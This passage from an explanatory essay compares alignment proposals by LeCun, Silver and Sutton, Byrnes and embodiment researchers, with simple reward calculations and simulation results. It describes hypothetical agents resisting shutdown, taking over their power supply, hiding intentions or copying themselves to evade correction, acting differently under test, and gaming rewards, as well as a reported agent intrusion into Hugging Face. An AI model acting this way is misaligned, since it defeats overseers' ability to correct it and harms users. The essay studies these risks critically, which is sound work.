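LeCun returned to social drives in August 2025, after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". Fortune (2025) describes Hinton's idea as having AI protect people as if they were its babies. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own plan, which he calls objective-driven AI. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two essential guardrails.

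He would add many simpler rules. According to The Decoder, one is that a robot shouldn't swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. A designer could write that rule today, because a robot can measure its arm's speed and its distance from people. Empathy and submission are much harder to specify because no sensor measures either.

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own startup, AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He is still confident, and in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he dismisses worries about recent incidents with AI agents, including July's, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments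 that should have contained them.

If he is right about the cause, better sandboxes would have prevented the attack. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers while doing what it was asked also has an objective with inadequate guardrails. LeCun's design puts the guardrails in the agent's objective, so a designer would have to get them right as well as build a secure sandbox.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

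Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn from the measured results of its actions. When people judge an agent's proposals in advance, they may reject good ideas they don't understand. A person might turn down an unusual cake recipe after reading it, but could report whether the cake was good after eating it.

Different users want different things, so no single measurement would work as the reward for all of them. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a reward suited to the user's goal. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust its choice of signals in response.

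For example, the network might at first reward the agent only for the user's steps. The user walks more, sleeps less and complains of exhaustion, so the network moves some of the weight from steps to sleep. Between complaints, the agent can learn from thousands of readings. Silver and Sutton hope to direct a great deal of learning this way with a small amount of human feedback.

In a footnote, they observe that user feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, with the network constructing an intrinsic reward that serves it. This is close to the optimal reward framework that Singh and colleagues tested on the simulated bird, with user satisfaction replacing the number of worms eaten. But reported satisfaction is a less reliable measure. The bird could raise its count only by eating worms, while a capable agent could raise a user's reported satisfaction in many ways, including by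 pressuring the user.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes replied to both plans, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI may well come from agents of this kind. His objection to the drives that LeCun lists rests on five premises:

1. The agent plans ahead, and prefers plans that it expects to leave it less hungry, hurt or bored.
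2. People may get in the way. They might refuse to recharge it, injure it or fail to protect it, or give it nothing interesting to do.
3. The agent can therefore gain by securing its own power supply, safety and freedom to explore. It might begin by sweet-talking people into recharging it and later arrange matters so that it no longer has to ask.
4. Humans have these drives too, but they are usually safe to live and work with because they also have social drives, such as compassion and a wish to follow norms.
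5. Nobody knows how to write social drives like these as a reward function.

If all five are true, an agent with the drives designers know how to write would have reasons to take control from people and no reason to care what happened to them.

The third premise is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to stay alive, gather resources and keep control of their situation. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". A set point weakens these reasons but doesn't remove them, as in the example of the spare chargers.

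An agent like this might behave well for a long time. Suppose a robot would gain 10 by taking over its power supply, but a failed attempt would lead people to shut it down, which is worth −50 to the robot. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth

10p − 50(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Below that, the robot cooperates, and its owner can't tell from its behaviour whether it cares about people. Suppose it also has a social drive that makes harming people worth −20. The attempt would then be worth −10 even if certain to succeed. A social drive can keep a powerful agent cooperative when the threat of being shut down no longer does.

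To support the fifth premise, Byrnes considers what an agent with LeCun's social drives might do. It could strap people to beds and keep them on morphine and heroin. They would be happy, free of pain and full of praise, and the agent would have their company all day. Its classifier would correctly detect their joy and gratitude, but the reward leaves out most of what matters to them. Byrnes doesn't claim that the agent would necessarily want to do this, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't do something similar.

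### Treating the agent well

One reply is that people have hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, so humans should treat their AIs kindly and not starve or hurt them. Byrnes answers that some people have all three drives but little compassion, and that treating them kindly doesn't make them compassionate. Sociopaths may cooperate to win someone's trust and then betray that person when it is to their advantage. In his essay on Silver and Sutton, he adds that psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths empathy sometimes only made them better at faking it, although appeals to their self-interest, such as staying out of prison, did help some of them.

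Byrnes also doesn't expect an agent to learn good manners by watching people. If it sees a man wait in a queue and get an ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream. It will queue if it wants ice cream and has no quicker way to get it. Most humans also want to fit in, so seeing others queue gives them another reason to queue.

Good treatment would still help, because it gives the robot less to gain from taking over. If it reduced the gain from 10 to 1 in the earlier example, the robot would need a 98% chance of success before it tried. This offers protection against a robot that is unsure it would win, but little against one that is confident.

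The comparison with sociopaths is only suggestive, because they have human brains and upbringings. An artificial agent without social drives might resemble them less than Byrnes expects, and it might also lack some of their motives, such as a desire for status.

### Removing the troublesome drives

Designers could also leave out hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes doubts that the agent would work at all without curiosity. He also points out that other goals lead to the same behaviour. An agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell has reasons to stay switched on, obtain equipment and prevent anyone from changing that goal.

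If a designer deletes the hunger term, the agent may still keep its battery charged, as Moreno-Bote and colleagues' variety-seeking agent did.

A variant of this reply keeps the drives but makes the agent consider only near-term rewards. An agent rewarded only for what happens in the next hour has no reason to start a takeover whose benefits are a year away. Byrnes accepts that this might help, and mentions MONA, a related technique that other researchers at Google DeepMind have studied. But he thinks it is too limiting, since carrying out long plans is one of the main attractions of the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. This limit matters less for modest jobs. A robot that thinks an hour ahead can still deliver parcels, though it probably couldn't run a delivery company.

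### Correcting the reward as faults appear

Silver and Sutton propose correcting the reward when it goes wrong. Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver discusses the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. Silver suggests that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress as the paperclips piled up and change what it was optimising. He says researchers haven't achieved this yet, and that making it safe will take an enormous amount of work.

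Byrnes replies that the agent could also reduce signs of distress by forcing people to hide them, or by altering the people. The other signals have similar loopholes. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

A designer who caught an agent doing any of this would switch it off, fix the reward and try again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and says it works well at present. In the game Coast Runners, for example, an agent learned to collect points by steering a burning boat in circles. A designer could respond by adding rewards for passing checkpoints along the racecourse.

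Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan around it. Someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, and an agent that thinks its designers may switch it off would also prepare, perhaps by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another computer. Warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, might appear first. But he fears that designers would train away whatever they noticed, think they had solved the problem, and carry on.

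LeCun expects much more time to react. Park (2026) quotes him in the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* as saying that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he believes that agents with built-in guardrails will be safe by construction.

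The comparison with jets works best for faults that show up in tests. An agent that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently, so passing a test would be weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a jet.

An agent can plan better without resisting every correction. Everitt and colleagues' diamond collector, for example, accepted correction when it planned as though its reward function would never change. This approach could preserve part of the debugging loop, but the agent would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't collect diamonds while it is off.

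### Where the disagreement depends on unknown facts

Nobody knows whether agents will learn to hide faults before designers learn to detect hidden ones. LeCun's reply holds only if detection comes first, or at least keeps pace. Pan and colleagues found abrupt failures in larger networks, which is a reason for caution, but those agents weren't hiding anything, and the designers could see the failures as soon as they happened.

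Designers also cannot be sure what an agent would come to want after training on a given reward. Byrnes avoids heroin even though it would be rewarding, and an agent might similarly learn to value honest cooperation early on and hold to it when cheating would earn more reward. It might also learn to value something that no designer intended. Byrnes thinks such errors are unlikely to cancel out the faults in the reward.

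Researchers don't know how human social drives work. Byrnes thinks some reward function and upbringing could probably produce a capable and kind AI, since most people are capable and fairly kind. He adds that people should stay open to the possibility that no practical version exists.

### Machines that have something to lose

Some researchers hope that drives like hunger and pain will make machines more caring, provided the machines are vulnerable as animals are. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect and repair a cut in its skin, which would be a real danger to it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains their reasoning that a robot whose owners keep it in perfect condition has no need for feelings, while one that has to keep itself within safe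 limits would need something like them to guide it.

Man and Damasio argue that a vulnerable robot needn't be dangerous, as long as it can also know what others feel. They suggest two rules: feel good, and feel empathy. The second rule requires what they call an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and those of others. So their proposal needs both vulnerability and the social drive that Byrnes says nobody can write.

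Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, make a bolder argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They begin with two conditions named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. An agent is part of the world, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs and even its policy. It is also mortal, in that it will drift into a state from which it can't recover unless it keeps working to avoid one.

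They argue that an agent in this position should seek empowerment, since the more its actions can affect the future, the more ways it has to stay alive. A dead agent has no empowerment because it can't affect anything. Over a long enough period, the agent will find that others can increase its options by sharing resources and information, so it gains by keeping them alive and able to act. It may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself. It should also become cautious about anything irreversible, including the drastic gambles that would be most dangerous in a powerful AI.

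The argument is weakest where it moves from needing others to caring about them. An agent that protects people because they are useful has a reason to stop when they aren't, and this kind of cooperation worries Byrnes. An agent that treated its partner as part of itself would be more dependable, but the paper only suggests how this might happen and doesn't show that it would.

Caution about irreversible events could also make an agent less safe. Permanent shutdown is the most irreversible event a mortal agent can face, so the agent has more reason to prevent it than almost anything else. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a drive to survive might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share people's priorities. But one shared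 priority, staying alive, could bring people and such agents into conflict if both needed the same power supply.

### Agents that share a partner's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested an explicit link between two agents' needs. They based their first simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Each agent has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. One agent controls the food and can either eat or pass food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

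The agent with the food learned under one of four conditions:

- It responded only to its own energy level.
- It could also see its partner's level.
- It couldn't see its partner's level but shared its need.
- It could see the level and shared the need.

Sharing a need meant adding half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

As in other homeostatic agents, the agent is rewarded when D falls. In this simulation the drive is about 3.00 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy, a difference of 2.94. If the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy, passing the food carries a 10% risk that the agent's own energy will drop, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Without the link, feeding the partner does not lower D, so the agent eats the food itself. The link gives the partner's drive a weight of 0.5, so feeding the partner lowers D by 1.47, which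 outweighs the 0.29, and the agent passes the food. On this one-step calculation, any weight above 0.1 would be enough. If both have low energy, the agent still feeds itself first.

Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents under each condition. Agents that didn't share their partner's need rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was starving. Agents that shared the need but couldn't see it passed food very often, as a precaution. Agents that shared the need and could also see it used that information to give food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

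The same pattern appeared in a row of five squares, with food at one end and the partner at the other, and in an open field where both agents could move. In the field, an agent sometimes had an accident and couldn't move until it was fed. Yoshida and Man show one agent fetching food for a stranded partner.

In those tests, the simulation told each agent its partner's exact energy level. In a further experiment, the agent had to work it out from an expression, a set of five numbers that depended on the partner's energy. Both agents turned energy into expressions in the same way, so an agent could learn to read its partner by studying how its own expression changed. The results for the row of squares were:

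| What the agent does with its partner's need | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Sees it | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shares it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Sees and shares it | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

*Average number of steps before either agent's energy left the safe range. Ranges cover two ways of giving the agent the information.*

A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last 333 steps, so the agents in the top row were probably letting their partners starve. The difference between the other two rows is less certain, because the margins of error overlap for agents that had learned to read expressions. Sharing also helped agents that had never learned to read expressions, which surprised Yoshida and Man.

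Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work as the most direct support for their account of care. The work supports Man and Damasio's link better than it supports the idea that care grows out of vulnerability. The agents without the link were also vulnerable, and the run ended for both if either failed, yet they didn't learn to help.

The reward probably explains why. An agent earns reward only when its drive falls, so one that keeps its energy steady earns about zero per step and loses almost nothing when it dies and the run ends. A fairer test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument would reward an agent for staying alive and make its survival depend on its partner's. The agent might well learn to help its partner. The experimenters could then end that dependence and see whether the agent kept helping.

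A robot would also have more trouble recognizing people's needs than these agents had recognizing each other's, because it can't learn what a hungry person looks like by observing its own face when its battery is low. It would need other training, and its estimate of a person's needs could be wrong in ways that experience of its own body wouldn't reveal.

### Reward function design as a field

Byrnes wants researchers to study the choice of reward as a subject in its own right, which he calls reward function design. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers draw on, which focuses on how the brain learns from rewards. He thinks the brain computes those rewards largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which this research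 mostly ignores.

The new field would include existing ideas, such as curiosity bonuses, reward shaping and methods that infer a reward from what people do. Byrnes thinks it also needs new kinds of reward. One reason is that a penalty for bad behaviour works only when something detects the behaviour, so it really penalises getting caught. If a lie earns an agent a reward of 1 and getting caught brings a penalty of 10, lying raises the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

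Byrnes suspects that human social drives avoid this problem because the brain's reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, not only on the results. Guilt about a lie, for example, is unpleasant even if nobody finds out. A designer copying this would need a reliable way to read an agent's intentions. That measure would itself be a proxy, and training against it might teach the agent to think in ways the measure misses.

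A defender of LeCun could say that this is too much to expect of his paper, which he presents as a position paper and which leaves most of its other parts unfinished too. Byrnes replies that if biologists published a plan for creating a new intelligent species and gave only a few sentences to whether it would care about humans, nobody would regard that as a detail to work out later. He would halt the rest of the project until someone had solved that problem.

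In the meantime, he asks anyone with a plan to publish the reward function as pseudocode so that others can look for ways to exploit it. Yoshida and Man's link is simple enough to check this way. A robot that shared a person's hunger would have a reason to feed someone who had chosen to fast, and nothing in the formula would make it ask first.
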